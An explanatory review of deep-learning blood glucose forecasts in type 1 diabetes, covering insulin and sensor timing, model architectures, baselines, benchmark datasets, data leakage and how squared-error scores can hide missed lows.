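# Deep-learning forecasts of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes: how error grids, squared error and prediction horizons are used to judge their safety

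## What a glucose forecast is for and how a wrong one does harm

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes almost no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into muscle and fat. People with the disease take insulin by injection or through a pump. They need a steady background supply (basal insulin) and single doses (boluses) to cover meals or lower high glucose. Each dose depends on a guess about where glucose is heading, and a forecast provides a numerical estimate. A model takes recent readings from a sensor under the skin, often with records of insulin doses and meals, and predicts glucose 30 minutes to several hours ahead. The time between the last reading and the predicted moment is the prediction horizon. Many recent models use deep learning, which fits the parameters of a many-layered neural network to recorded data.

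Researchers judge these models mainly by the average size of their errors and by the Clarke error grid, a 1987 chart that sorts the errors of blood glucose meters by the treatment mistakes they could cause. Whether a good score on either means that a forecast is safe depends on how a wrong forecast can hurt someone, which in turn depends on how insulin and food act in the body.

### Slow insulin, fast meals

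Food begins to raise glucose within minutes. In people with diabetes, glucose generally peaks one to two hours after the start of a meal, according to the American Diabetes Association's treatment standards (*Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, 2024). Insulin injected under the skin has to enter the blood before it can counter that rise. Even Lyumjev, which contains additives that speed absorption, takes 40 to 45 minutes to reach its highest concentration in the blood, according to *Nano-Amounts of Glucagon Premixed With Fast-Acting Insulin Lispro* (2025).

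The effect on glucose comes later still. In *Faster insulin action is associated with improved glycaemic outcomes*, researchers followed adults with type 1 diabetes through 12-week periods of pump treatment and estimated that rapid-acting insulin lowered glucose most strongly 72 to 79 minutes after delivery. Laboratory experiments with higher doses had put the peak at 90 to 100 minutes. Both rapid-acting insulin and regular human insulin, the older mealtime type, keep lowering glucose for hours after the peak. Regular insulin acts for five to eight hours, and longer at larger doses, while rapid-acting insulins wear off sooner.

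Doctors therefore advise people to inject insulin 10 to 20 minutes before eating, but many inject later. If someone takes a bigger dose to flatten the glucose peak after a meal, part of the insulin is still working after the body has absorbed the food, and glucose drops too low some hours later. The same thing can happen when someone takes a second bolus while the first is still active, which is called bolus stacking. People can eat more to raise their glucose, but they can't remove insulin they have already injected.

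### The thresholds and the two kinds of harm

Four thresholds divide the glucose scale, given here in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL). Many countries use mmol/L instead, and 1 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL. The American Diabetes Association adapted its table of ranges from an international consensus, *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation* (Battelino, Danne and colleagues, 2019).

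| Glucose (mg/dL) | Name | Goal for most adults |
|---|---|---|
| below 54 | level 2 hypoglycemia | under 1% of the time |
| below 70 | hypoglycemia, all levels | under 4% |
| 70 to 180 | time in range | over 70% |
| above 180 | hyperglycemia, all levels | under 25% |
| above 250 | level 2 hyperglycemia | under 5% |

Low blood glucose does harm quickly. Around 70 mg/dL a healthy body starts to release stress hormones, and a person may notice shaking, sweating, hunger or a racing heart. Below 54 mg/dL the brain begins to run short of glucose. A severe episode, in which the person needs someone else's help to recover, can progress to loss of consciousness, seizure, coma or death. Some people, often after many years of diabetes or repeated lows, lose the early symptoms, and their first sign may be confusion. Treatment is simple if it comes in time. *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia* recommends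 taking glucose as soon as the level is below 70 mg/dL, and again after 15 minutes if it is still low.

High glucose does its damage mostly over years. Cells in the retina, kidneys and nerves take up glucose without needing insulin, so they cannot keep out the excess when blood glucose is high. The Diabetes Control and Complications Trial compared intensive with standard treatment in people with type 1 diabetes. A1C, a blood test that reflects average glucose over two to three months, was about 7% in the intensive group (an average of roughly 154 mg/dL) and about 9% in the standard group (212 mg/dL). Damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves arose or worsened at rates 50 to 76% lower in the intensive group. Extreme hyperglycemia can also cause a life-threatening metabolic crisis, but an hour at 200 mg/dL does very little harm by itself, while an hour at 45 mg/dL can kill.

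### What the sensor reports

The readings used in a forecast come from a continuous glucose monitor (CGM). *Monitoring of Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a sensor under the skin that detects changes in glucose, a transmitter that relays the signal, and a receiver that converts it into a number, usually every five minutes. The sensor sits in the fluid between cells (interstitial fluid), not in blood, and an algorithm estimates blood glucose from its measurements.

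That estimate lags behind blood glucose because glucose takes time to cross from the capillaries into the fluid, and the device adds further delay as glucose diffuses through the sensor's membranes and software smooths the signal. *Hypoglycaemia in type 1 diabetes*, a 2018 review, gives 3 to 10 minutes for the crossing from blood to fluid. *Myths and methodologies* (2024) reports an average of 5 to 6 minutes in healthy adults, and lags as short as about 2 minutes with newer sensors. *Expanding the horizon of continuous glucose monitoring* (2024) puts the lag at 8 to 10 minutes with the device's delay included. The lag hardly matters when glucose is steady, but during a fast fall the sensor may read 18 to 27 mg/dL above blood glucose. The 2018 review gives the example of a display of about 72 or 81 mg/dL, which looks fine, while blood glucose is at 54 or lower.

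Sensors also make measurement errors. The usual summary is the mean absolute relative difference (MARD), the average size of the error as a percentage of the reference value researchers check a reading against. In a trial of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 against laboratory blood tests, the MARD was 7.8%. Results can look worse in home use. *Factory-Calibrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2023) compared three other sensors with fingersticks in 12 adults who wore all three at once, and found MARDs of 10.2% for the Dexcom G6, 11.9% for the Guardian 4 and 16.3% for the FreeStyle Libre 2. Fingersticks have errors too, so sensor error does not account for all of the difference between the two.

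An error averaged over the whole glucose range reveals little about accuracy at the low end, where a meta-analysis cited in *Myths and methodologies* found that CGMs detect hypoglycemia poorly. Torimoto and Okada (2026) report in *Trends in accuracy management of continuous glucose monitoring systems* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a sensor that is to replace fingersticks to have at least 85% of its readings below 70 mg/dL within 15 mg/dL of the reference. A sensor can therefore pass with about one low reading in seven off by more than 15 mg/dL. They also warn that an error of 15 to 20 mg/dL can be enough to cause an excessive dose or a missed low when software controls the insulin.

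Errors in CGM readings also affect how forecasts are judged, because researchers check a forecast against the later CGM reading. They usually have nothing else to check it against, since nobody draws blood every five minutes for weeks. Suppose that blood glucose has fallen to 54 mg/dL but the sensor, lagging, shows 78. A forecast of 78 then scores as perfect and a forecast of 54 scores as 24 mg/dL wrong, though only the second would have been useful to the person. Witthauer, Mendez and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies between current displayed and auto‐logged glucose values in FreeStyle Libre 3*, compared the displayed and logged values in 24 people and found that they do not always agree. A stored record may therefore also differ from what the wearer saw and acted on.

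### Alarm, advice and automatic dosing

A forecast can serve as an alarm for low glucose. The person gets a warning while glucose is still normal and can eat something before the low arrives, and the prediction makes up for some of the sensor's lag. For this use, the forecast needs to fall on the right side of the alarm threshold, early enough for sugar to work, but the exact number hardly matters. False alarms also do harm, because people eat when they don't need to and learn to ignore the warnings.

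The second use is advice, where software shows the person a predicted value or suggests a dose, and the person decides. Such software need not forecast glucose. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance*, for example, describes a prescription app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes, whose bodies still make some insulin. The person can at least check the software. When a sensor reading does not fit the symptoms, the standard instruction is to measure glucose with a fingerstick. But a fingerstick measures only current glucose, so it cannot confirm a forecast for an hour ahead.

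In automated insulin delivery, software adjusts a pump from CGM readings, and a forecast can feed straight into the dose, so a wrong forecast can change the dose before anyone has looked at it. *From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) describes one commercial system, Control-IQ, which raises and lowers basal insulin, can suspend delivery when it predicts a low, and gives correction boluses by itself, while the user still starts the boluses for meals. More people are likely to rely on such systems because the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards recommend CGM from diagnosis for everyone on insulin and drop the old prerequisites for starting automated delivery (American College of Physicians, *ADA's Standards of Care for 2026 released*, 2025).

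Each use needs a different prediction horizon. Eating sugar takes about 15 minutes to work, so a warning half an hour ahead is useful. Suspending a pump works more slowly because the insulin already delivered keeps acting. Choosing a bolus requires a forecast that covers at least the time the insulin acts, and Namazi and Shakeri follow each change of dose for four hours.

### The same 40 mg/dL

Take a forecast that misses by 40 mg/dL. If it was 240 and the later reading is 200, both values lie in the same band, and as a warning of low glucose the forecast did no harm at all. Even a dose based on it may turn out all right. Say that one unit of insulin lowers this person's glucose by 50 mg/dL and that the target is 120. The forecast calls for 2.4 units where 1.6 would have done, and the extra 0.8 units take glucose down to 80 instead. That is still in range. (With a target of 100 the same mistake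 would have ended at 60, so "harmless" depends on what the person does with the number.)

If the later reading is 60 mg/dL, forecasts of 100 and 20 are both wrong by 40. With the forecast of 100, no alarm sounds, the pump keeps delivering insulin, and the person may be driving. The forecast of 20 would have prompted the person to take sugar at once, which is the right response to a reading of 60. The usual measure of average error squares each error, so both forecasts score 1,600.

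Two recalls of FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors, one for each direction of error, suggest that a forecast should not simply err on the low side. In July 2024 Abbott recalled sensors from three lots that could read too high. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall* lists severe hypoglycemia as the danger and reports two injuries and no deaths. The November 2025 recall covered certain FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors that read too low. According to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, such readings over an extended period may lead people to eat too much carbohydrate and to skip or delay insulin. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem.

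These counts cannot show which error is worse, since they depend on how many people wore faulty sensors and for how long. They do suggest that forecasting too low, which looks cautious, is no longer cautious if it persists. One forecast that is 40 mg/dL too low leads to an unnecessary snack, but a model that runs low day after day could keep its user short of insulin.

### Measuring the present, predicting a future that can change

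The recalled sensors misreported current glucose. A laboratory can confirm such an error by testing blood taken at the same minute, and nothing the wearer does afterwards changes whether the reading was right. A forecast predicts a future glucose level, which the person who sees it may act to prevent.

Suppose that at noon a sensor reads 95 mg/dL and falling, and the forecast for 12:30 is 60. The person eats some glucose tablets, and at 12:30 the sensor reads 105. Compared with that reading, the forecast was 45 mg/dL too low and the warning was a false alarm. But the forecast may have been correct when it was made, and the warning may have prevented the low by prompting the person to eat. Nobody can find out, because nobody can observe what the person's glucose would have been without the tablets.

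Researchers mostly test new models on old recordings, made when no one could see the models' forecasts. But the people in those recordings were treating themselves. They looked at their sensors and ate, and if they wore an automated system, their pumps cut insulin ahead of predicted lows. A model trained on such data therefore learns how glucose behaves under treatment. Its forecast of 90 mg/dL may be right on average only because people in that situation usually have a snack. If a user sees the 90, feels reassured and skips the snack, their glucose may fall below the forecast.

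Dosing makes the difficulty worse, because the model must then predict glucose under a dose that nobody has given yet. Namazi and Shakeri note that automated systems deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a model trained on their recordings can wrongly learn that more insulin goes with higher glucose. Such a model could predict ordinary days well and still be wrong about whether an extra unit would raise or lower glucose. A blood glucose meter cannot fail this way. The Clarke grid, which was made for meters, treats the reference value as a fixed fact about the patient, but when a forecast is in use, that value depends partly on what the patient did after seeing the forecast.

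## How deep-learning models forecast glucose and how they are tested

Exercise, stress, sleep and illness all affect glucose levels, but few datasets record them well, so most models use at most glucose, insulin and carbohydrate records.

### One forecast, step by step

In *Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks for Glucose Prediction*, Li, Daniels and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network for each of ten adults with type 1 diabetes who had taken part in a six-month trial in London. Each forecast uses the previous two hours of data at five-minute intervals, which gives 24 glucose readings and 24 entries each for carbohydrates and insulin boluses. Nearly all the carbohydrate and bolus entries are zero, because people eat and bolus only a few times a day. The software removes implausible readings, fills gaps and smooths out jitter.

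The network turns these 72 numbers into one, the predicted change in glucose by 12:30. If the last reading is 142 mg/dL and the output is −17, the forecast is 125 mg/dL. An output of zero repeats the last reading, so the network only has to learn how glucose changes from that reading.

The network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a program runs the network on many past windows, compares each output with the reading that followed, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Li and colleagues minimized the average size of the error, while many later models minimize the average squared error.

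They trained a second network to forecast glucose 60 minutes ahead. Other models return a trajectory at once, for instance twelve values that cover the next hour in five-minute steps. The phrase "60-minute error" can therefore mean either the error at the sixtieth minute or the average error over the hour.

The window ends at noon. If the person starts lunch at 12:10, a forecast for 12:15 is hardly affected, but a forecast for 13:00 can miss most of the rise in glucose, however good the network is.

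### Memory in an LSTM

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the window in order, one five-minute step at a time, and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. That list is its memory, or cell state. At every step three small calculations, the gates, produce values between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old state to keep, the input gate how much new information to add, and the output gate how much of the state to pass on as the result of the step:

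c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh(c(t))

Here c is the cell state, h is the result, and f, i and o are the three gates. The new information g comes from the current input x(t) and the previous result h(t−1). Each gate is a weighted sum of x(t) and h(t−1), which the function σ maps to the range from 0 to 1. The forget gate, for example, is f(t) = σ(W·x(t) + U·h(t−1) + b), and training sets W, U and b separately for each gate.

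Suppose an insulin bolus at 11:00 raises one number in the state to 1. If the forget gate for that number stays at 0.99, 0.89 of it is left at noon, twelve steps later. If the gate stays at 0.8, only 0.07 is left. The higher value is useful here because insulin lowers glucose most strongly more than an hour after delivery. The network has to learn this delay from the recordings, and its gates settle at suitable values only if the recordings show the delay clearly enough.

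### Convolutions and attention

Li and colleagues put convolutional layers in front of the LSTM. A convolutional layer slides a short row of weights, the kernel, along the window, multiplying the readings at each position by the weights and adding up the products. A kernel with negative weights at its early end and positive weights at its late end gives a large output wherever in the window glucose is rising. The kernels in their first layer span eight readings, or about 40 minutes. Pooling layers then keep only the largest output from each small group of neighbors, so the LSTM gets a shorter sequence of patterns instead of raw readings.

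The researchers removed one part of the network at a time to measure what each contributed. At 60 minutes, the root mean squared error (RMSE), the field's usual measure of average error, was 33.3 mg/dL for the full network, 36.3 without the convolutional layers and 36.0 without the LSTM. At 30 minutes, including the convolutional layers lowered the RMSE by 1.1 mg/dL and including the LSTM lowered it by 0.4, which is weak evidence of a benefit with only ten people.

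A transformer uses attention instead of a step-by-step memory. For each moment in the window, it computes how relevant every other moment is, turns those scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average. A bolus from three hours ago can then affect the forecast directly, without being carried through 36 updates of a cell state. *Improving Long Term Glucose Prediction Accuracy* (Huang, Qi and Zhang, 2026) cites recent work in which transformers predicted glucose better than plain recurrent networks, but in its own comparison both LSTMs and existing transformers had serious trouble with long horizons.

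Jeffries, Wolff and colleagues (2026) built GluForecast, a small transformer, for their benchmark of forecasting models, *MetaboNet-Bench*. It has twelve outputs, one for each five-minute step of the next hour, and like the 2018 network it predicts changes from the last reading. At each position in the sequence it can use only earlier readings. In training, errors at 60 minutes count twice as much as errors at five minutes, because the near future is easy to predict and would otherwise get more of the training than it needs.

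### Larger and pretrained models

Several newer models are much larger or are trained on much more data. Gluformer, a 2022 transformer with 11.2 million parameters, takes glucose readings and their timestamps and returns a probability distribution of future glucose instead of a single number. The distribution is a mixture of several curves, so in principle it can have one peak at 110 mg/dL and another at 65 mg/dL when the person may or may not have a snack.

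CGM-LSM, a 2025 transformer that its developers trained on almost 16 million CGM readings, predicts the next glucose reading much as a language model predicts the next word. To forecast an hour ahead from noon, a model of this kind predicts the reading for 12:05, adds it to its input as if the sensor had measured it, predicts 12:10, and so on for twelve steps, so an early error affects later predictions. GluFormer, which is unrelated to the similarly named Gluformer, works the same way. Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues trained it on recordings from 10,812 adults (*A foundation model for continuous glucose monitoring data*, 2026). Most of these adults did not have diabetes, so the recordings contain little information about the effects of injected insulin.

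UniTS's developers pretrained it on time series from activity sensors, health care, engineering and finance, and Jeffries and colleagues then adapted it to glucose. The hope is that a network that has learned how time series behave in general needs fewer glucose recordings to forecast well.

The evidence for that hope is mixed. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Time-Series Foundation Models and Multimodal Dietary Context for CGM Forecasting*, tested four general models on data from 145 people with type 1 diabetes and 404 people who had type 2 diabetes or no diabetes. Without training on glucose data, they did not consistently beat Elastic Net, a linear method, or PatchTST, a transformer trained only on the glucose task. Further training on glucose data cut the RMSE of one model, Chronos-Bolt, by 6.5 to 18.4% in the type 1 group. So pretraining seems to help, but not enough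 to make training on glucose data unnecessary.

GlucoFM, a model that Google Research announced in August 2026, forecasts glucose only after meals and not in type 1 diabetes. Li, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *GlucoFM*, designed it mainly to condense a day of readings into a summary from which a simple classifier can recognize conditions such as insulin resistance. One part of the network handles the slow trend in the readings and another handles short deviations from it. To forecast the next two hours of glucose, the researchers combined the summary of the day before a meal with the last hour of readings, the meal's nutrients and facts about the person. They did not include insulin doses. They tested the forecasts on 874 meals eaten by 34 people, from a dataset of people with type 2 diabetes, prediabetes or normal glucose, and the average error was about 22 mg/dL.

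*GlucoAgent* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed network with a large language model, Claude Opus 5. The model receives a file of one person's records up to the moment of the forecast, then writes and runs Python programs to analyse it. It may look up how the person responded to similar lunches, fit a curve to a current rise, or try several rules on earlier windows before submitting its forecast with a reason. It ran a median of seven programs per forecast. In a test of 30-minute forecasts for people with type 1 diabetes, using only twelve hours of glucose readings, its RMSE was 20.8 mg/dL, compared with 20.3 for the best general time-series model.

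### The baselines

Those scores mean little without a baseline that uses no learning. In the same test, repeating the last reading as the forecast gave an RMSE of 24.2 mg/dL, which was better than the 25.5 mg/dL from Timer, a large pretrained neural network.

The persistence forecast, also called zero-order hold or last observation carried forward, repeats the last reading. If g(t) is the reading at time t, the forecast for every horizon h is g(t). Persistence is hard to beat at short horizons because glucose often changes slowly. At any horizon, its error shows how difficult the dataset is to forecast, since every model, including persistence, looks good on a group of people with steady glucose.

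Linear extrapolation assumes that the current trend will continue. Jeffries and colleagues take the slope over the last 15 minutes:

forecast(t + h) = g(t) + h × (g(t) − g(t − 15)) / 15

Linear extrapolation assumes that the recent trend will continue. If glucose has fallen from 150 to 135 mg/dL in 15 minutes, the forecast is 105 at 30 minutes and 75 at 60. This works briefly and then fails badly, because glucose changes direction. In one benchmark, extrapolation was more accurate than persistence, which assumes glucose will stay at its current level, up to 15 minutes ahead, but less accurate from 20 minutes on.

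Ridge regression is the simplest baseline that learns anything. The forecast is a weighted sum of past values, in this case the last two hours of glucose, insulin and carbohydrates, plus the time. Training picks the weights w that minimize

Σ (y − w·x)² + α Σ w²

where y is the later reading and x the list of inputs. The second term penalizes large weights. Without it, two neighboring readings that are nearly identical could end up with enormous weights of opposite sign that happen to cancel out in the training data and go wrong elsewhere. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

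Ridge regression is the baseline that deep learning most needs to beat, because it uses the same information and runs on any device. At a 30-minute horizon in Jeffries and colleagues' benchmark, RMSE was 26.3 mg/dL for persistence, 22.0 for ridge regression and 20.0 for GluForecast, the best model. Ridge regression, with 1,048 parameters, achieved about two-thirds of the best neural network's improvement over persistence.

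### From twelve people to 1,895

Much of the literature uses OhioT1DM, a dataset available since 2018 to researchers who sign an agreement. *MetaboNet* (Wolff, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 people with eight weeks of data each, all wearing the Medtronic Enlite sensor. That is fewer than 200,000 readings in total. Jeffries and colleagues instead report six people and six weeks. With so few people, one person whose glucose swings widely can noticeably change a model's average score.

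Jeffries and colleagues also cite a 2020 comparison in which Xie and Wang warned that the inputs in OhioT1DM may not vary enough within each person. If someone always takes about the same insulin dose with about the same breakfast, no method can separate the insulin's effect from the food's.

MetaboNet, released in January 2026, pools existing datasets that have both CGM readings and insulin records. It covers 3,135 people, and anyone can download the data for 1,895 of them for research. For the rest, researchers must apply to the original studies, and Wolff and colleagues supply code that converts those files to the same format. The data use common units and five-minute intervals, with pump rates converted to the amount of insulin delivered in each interval.

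Pooled datasets keep the problems of the original records. Wolff and colleagues warn that a zero for carbohydrates or insulin can mean missing data, and a blank can mean no delivery. If a person ate a sandwich and did not log it, the record shows glucose rising with no recorded cause.

The public part is also less varied than one might expect from 13 sources. One of them, an observational study of people using Loop, an open-source system for automated insulin delivery, supplies 845 of the 1,895 people and about 60% of the time for which both glucose and insulin records exist. Software was already adjusting these people's insulin, which can mislead a model about the effect of a dose. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by keeping only data recorded outside automated control, but this left fewer participants, reducing one study from 90 people to 21.

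### MetaboNet-Bench

Jeffries and colleagues published MetaboNet-Bench in June 2026 to compare models on the same data under the same rules. Each model receives 15 hours of history (180 glucose readings with the matching insulin and carbohydrate entries) and forecasts glucose at five-minute steps up to 60 minutes ahead. The main score is for the 30-minute forecast. Besides RMSE, the benchmark reports MARD and the zones of a recent error grid, and breaks the scores down by glucose range.

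The researchers left out four sources that lacked carbohydrate records. They also excluded people who inject insulin instead of using a pump, since long-acting insulin works for longer than the 15 hours the models can use. By their table, at most about 1,200 people remain, roughly 70% of them from the Loop study.

| Model | Type | Inputs besides glucose | History used | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
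| Persistence | repeats the last reading | none | 1 reading | none |
| Linear extrapolation | extends the recent slope | none | 15 minutes | none |
| Ridge | weighted sum | insulin, carbohydrates, time | 2 hours | 1,048 |
| LightGBM | decision trees | insulin, carbohydrates, time | 2 hours | not fixed |
| LSTM | recurrent network | insulin, carbohydrates | 15 hours | 202,000 |
| GluForecast | transformer | insulin, carbohydrates, time | 14 hours | 819,000 |
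| UniTS | pretrained general model | insulin, carbohydrates | 15 hours | 2.69 million |
| Gluformer | transformer that returns a distribution | time | 15 hours | 11.2 million |

The LSTM outperformed Gluformer at the 30-minute horizon, although it had only a fiftieth as many parameters, and it still did so after the researchers removed its insulin and carbohydrate inputs.

Those inputs lowered the 30-minute RMSE by only 0.1 to 0.7 mg/dL for the five models that Jeffries and colleagues tested with and without them. In 2024, Sergazinov had similarly concluded from an earlier benchmark, GlucoBench, that no model yet took full advantage of extra inputs. One reason may be that people log carbohydrates a few times a day at best, whereas pumps log insulin every five minutes. Another may be that most of a bolus's effect comes more than half an hour after it is given. Whatever the reason, a model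 can score well on the benchmark while making little use of insulin, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model to choose a dose.

The test set holds about 15% of the data. About a tenth of the people from each source appear only in the test set, which imitates forecasting for new users. For a tenth of the remaining people, the first half of the recording goes to training and the second half to the test set, which imitates forecasting for returning users.

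### One model for everyone, or one for each person

People differ in how strongly insulin works on them, how fast they absorb food and how they live, which is a reason to train a separate model for each person, as Li and colleagues did in 2018. However, a new user has no data to train on. Li and colleagues' network had an RMSE of 21.1 mg/dL at 30 minutes when trained on three months of a person's recordings, and 22.3 mg/dL when trained on one month. A simple linear model trained on three months of data had an RMSE of 21.6 mg/dL on the same people.

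Most of the newer models are population models, which learn from many people at once and work for a new person from the first day. In MetaboNet-Bench, GluForecast had a slightly lower error for people whose earlier data had been in its training set (19.7 mg/dL) than for new people (20.1). Persistence, which involves no training, also had a lower error for the first group (25.9 against 26.4), so most of the difference probably comes from that group having steadier glucose. None of these models was built to take advantage of a person's earlier data, however, so the test gives little indication of how much a personal model could gain.

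Researchers can combine the two by continuing to train a population model on one person's data, which Jeffries and colleagues name as a possible next step for the benchmark. GlucoAgent goes further and works out a new analysis from the person's own history for each forecast. On a dataset with meal logs, giving it a person's whole glucose history instead of the last twelve hours lowered its average RMSE by 3.6 mg/dL, and adding the meal logs and other records lowered it by another 1.4 mg/dL. The dataset had no one with type 1 diabetes, so it is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to that group.

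### Data leakage

A test of a forecasting model is only useful if the model has not already seen the glucose values it has to predict. In 2021 Martínez-Delgado and colleagues reported an LSTM that forecast glucose one hour ahead with an RMSE of 9.2 mg/dL. They had replaced the raw carbohydrate and insulin entries with curves that imitate absorption in the body, which seemed to cut the error from 15.5 mg/dL. *Comment on Martínez-Delgado et al. Using Absorption Models for Insulin and Carbohydrates* (2024) describes what a group at Carleton College found after requesting and receiving the code so that they could use the method.

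The original code cut the recordings into two-hour windows, each starting five minutes after the one before, and randomly assigned 60% of them to training, 20% to validation (used for tuning) and 20% to testing. A window from 9:00 to 10:55 could be in the training set and the window from 9:05 to 11:00 in the test set, with 23 of their 24 time points in common. The values to predict, an hour later, would also be only five minutes apart, and glucose rarely changes much in five minutes. A network could therefore score well by memorizing the training windows and returning the value that followed the closest one. About 84% of test windows would have at least one immediate neighbor in the training set.

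The Carleton group changed only how the data were split, using the first 60% for training, the next 20% for validation and the last 20% for testing. The RMSE of the seven versions of the model rose from between 7 and 11 mg/dL to between 68 and 88. Persistence, which repeats the last reading, had an RMSE of about 43 on the same data, so every version did far worse. The version that had looked best was now second worst. The group suspects that the networks had overfitted, learning the details of the training data instead of the underlying patterns. This experiment therefore no longer supports using absorption curves, though they may still be a good idea.

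Comparing the result with a persistence forecast would have revealed the problem. An error of 9 mg/dL an hour ahead is implausibly low when persistence gets 43 and no model in MetaboNet-Bench came below 33.

The mistake also occurs outside glucose forecasting. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared LSTM scores from splitting a series into training and test sets before and after cutting it into windows. Cutting the windows first exaggerated accuracy most under ten-fold cross-validation, which rotates the test set through ten parts of the data, and in one experiment the apparent improvement was 19%.

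Other leaks are smaller and harder to spot. A smoothing filter usually averages readings on both sides of a point, so smoothing a whole recording before cutting it into windows mixes future values into the inputs. GlucoFM avoids this by using only current and past readings in its filter. Filling gaps can also leak future values. The software draws a straight line from the last reading before the gap to the first one after it, so if a forecast is made at a moment inside the gap, its inputs depend on a later reading. Jeffries and colleagues fill gaps of up to 30 minutes this way, and Zhang and colleagues fill gaps of up to two hours, so some of their targets may be filled-in values rather than measurements. Li and colleagues left filled-in points out of their scores in 2018.

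Pooling data from several studies can also leak test data into training, because the same person may have taken part in more than one study. Wolff and colleagues found 788 duplicated days from five people in MetaboNet and deleted the copies. The remaining data from those five people may still be listed under more than one identity, so a split by patient could put the same person in both the training and test sets. This should have little effect on the results, since it involves only five of 3,135 people.

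## What mean squared error measures and what it hides

To compute the RMSE, researchers subtract the later CGM reading y from each forecast ŷ, square the difference, average the squares over all n forecasts and take the square root. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the MARD start from the same differences:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŷ − y)²

RMSE = √MSE

MAE = (1/n) Σ |ŷ − y|

MARD = (100%/n) Σ |ŷ − y| / y

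The MSE comes in squared units, so papers usually report its root, which is in mg/dL. The MAE is the average size of a miss. Under the MARD, an error of 20 mg/dL counts as 40% at a reading of 50 and as 8% at 250. Some forecasting papers, including *GLYFE* (2020), a benchmark of personalized models, report the same quantity as the mean absolute percentage error. (The MARD formula in Jeffries and colleagues' appendix lacks the division by y, which would make it the MAE, but their tables give percentages.)

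Squaring makes large errors count for more. Two errors of 20 mg/dL have an MAE and an RMSE of 20, while errors of 10 and 30 have the same MAE but an RMSE of 22.4. *Study of Short-Term Personalized Glucose Predictive Models on Type-1 Diabetic Children* (2020) favours RMSE over MAE for this reason, since even a rare large error can have disastrous consequences.

### Why forecasts drift toward common values

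Jeffries and colleagues trained their LSTM and GluForecast to minimize the MSE, and ridge regression minimizes the MSE plus a penalty on large weights. Training on the MSE affects what the models forecast when future glucose is uncertain.

Suppose that someone's glucose has fallen from 105 mg/dL at 11:45 to 90 at noon. In the training data, 30% of people in this situation were at 60 mg/dL half an hour later, and 70% had eaten something and were at 110. The inputs do not reveal who will eat, so the model has to give everyone the same forecast a. Its expected squared error is

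0.3 × (60 − a)² + 0.7 × (110 − a)²

which is smallest at a = 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 110 = 95. The same holds for any uncertain outcome y, because

E[(y − a)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − a)²

The variance does not depend on the forecast, so a model minimizes its mean squared error by forecasting the expected value E[y], which here is 95. Nobody's glucose reached that level. A forecast of 95 sets off no alarm, although three people in ten were about to go low.

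Minimizing the MAE, as Li and colleagues did in 2018, would give an even higher forecast, because the best forecast under the MAE is the median outcome. The median here is 110 mg/dL, since more than half of the people had that outcome.

The forecast of 95 is a correct average, but it omits the 30% chance of low glucose, which a predicted distribution like Gluformer's can include.

Averages lie between the extremes, so forecasts of this kind vary less than glucose does. If every forecast equals the expected value, then

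Var(readings) = Var(forecasts) + MSE

If the readings in a dataset have a standard deviation of 60 mg/dL, forecasts with an RMSE of 20 have a standard deviation of √(3600 − 400), or about 57. With an RMSE of 33, as GluForecast had at 60 minutes, it is about 50. The less information the inputs contain about the next hour, the closer the forecasts stay to the average reading, and the fewer lows and highs the model predicts.

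### Ten forecasts

Two models each make ten forecasts. Model 1 is wrong by 20 mg/dL every time. Model 2 is exactly right nine times, but the tenth time it forecasts 115 when the later reading is 52. The MARD calculation assumes that the other nine readings are all 130.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors (mg/dL) | 20 ten times | 0 nine times, 63 once |
| MSE | 400 | 396.9 |
| RMSE (mg/dL) | 20.0 | 19.9 |
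| MAE (mg/dL) | 20.0 | 6.3 |
| MARD | 17.7% | 12.1% |

Model 2 is better on all four measures. Yet someone who relied on it would have seen a forecast of 115 before a reading below 54, and could have gone to sleep or started driving. Model 1's forecast for the same moment was either 32, which would have prompted the person to take sugar, or 72, which would not have set off an alarm at 70. So Model 1 isn't safe either, but a person who sees 72 has more reason to check again than one who sees 115.

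Squaring gave the miss a heavy weight, and it accounts for all of Model 2's MSE, but nine perfect forecasts were enough to offset it. With more perfect forecasts, an even larger miss can be offset. A model that is wrong in one forecast out of ten has a lower RMSE than a model that is always off by 20 mg/dL, as long as the miss is smaller than 63.2 mg/dL. With one wrong forecast in a hundred, the limit is 200 mg/dL.

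### Few lows in the data

Real recordings contain few lows. Someone who meets the consensus goals spends less than 4% of the time below 70 mg/dL, which is fewer than 12 of the 288 readings in a day. If a model is off by 20 mg/dL on every forecast for a week, its RMSE is 20.0 mg/dL. If it is instead off by 63 mg/dL on the six readings of one half-hour low, its RMSE for the week rises to 20.3. That increase is smaller than the gap between GluForecast (19.95) and UniTS (20.44) at 30 minutes in MetaboNet-Bench. A modest improvement on ordinary readings would therefore more than offset the effect on RMSE of missing such a low every week.

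Rodríguez León, Avilés-Pérez and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Bias in the Evaluation of Blood Glucose Prediction Models*, looked for this effect in a dataset of over 22.5 million glucose values from people with type 1 diabetes. They trained an LSTM to forecast 30 and 60 minutes ahead, then scored it over the whole glucose range and separately for low, normal and high glucose. The whole-range scores could appear satisfactory, but the model had significant deficiencies in the hypoglycemic range.

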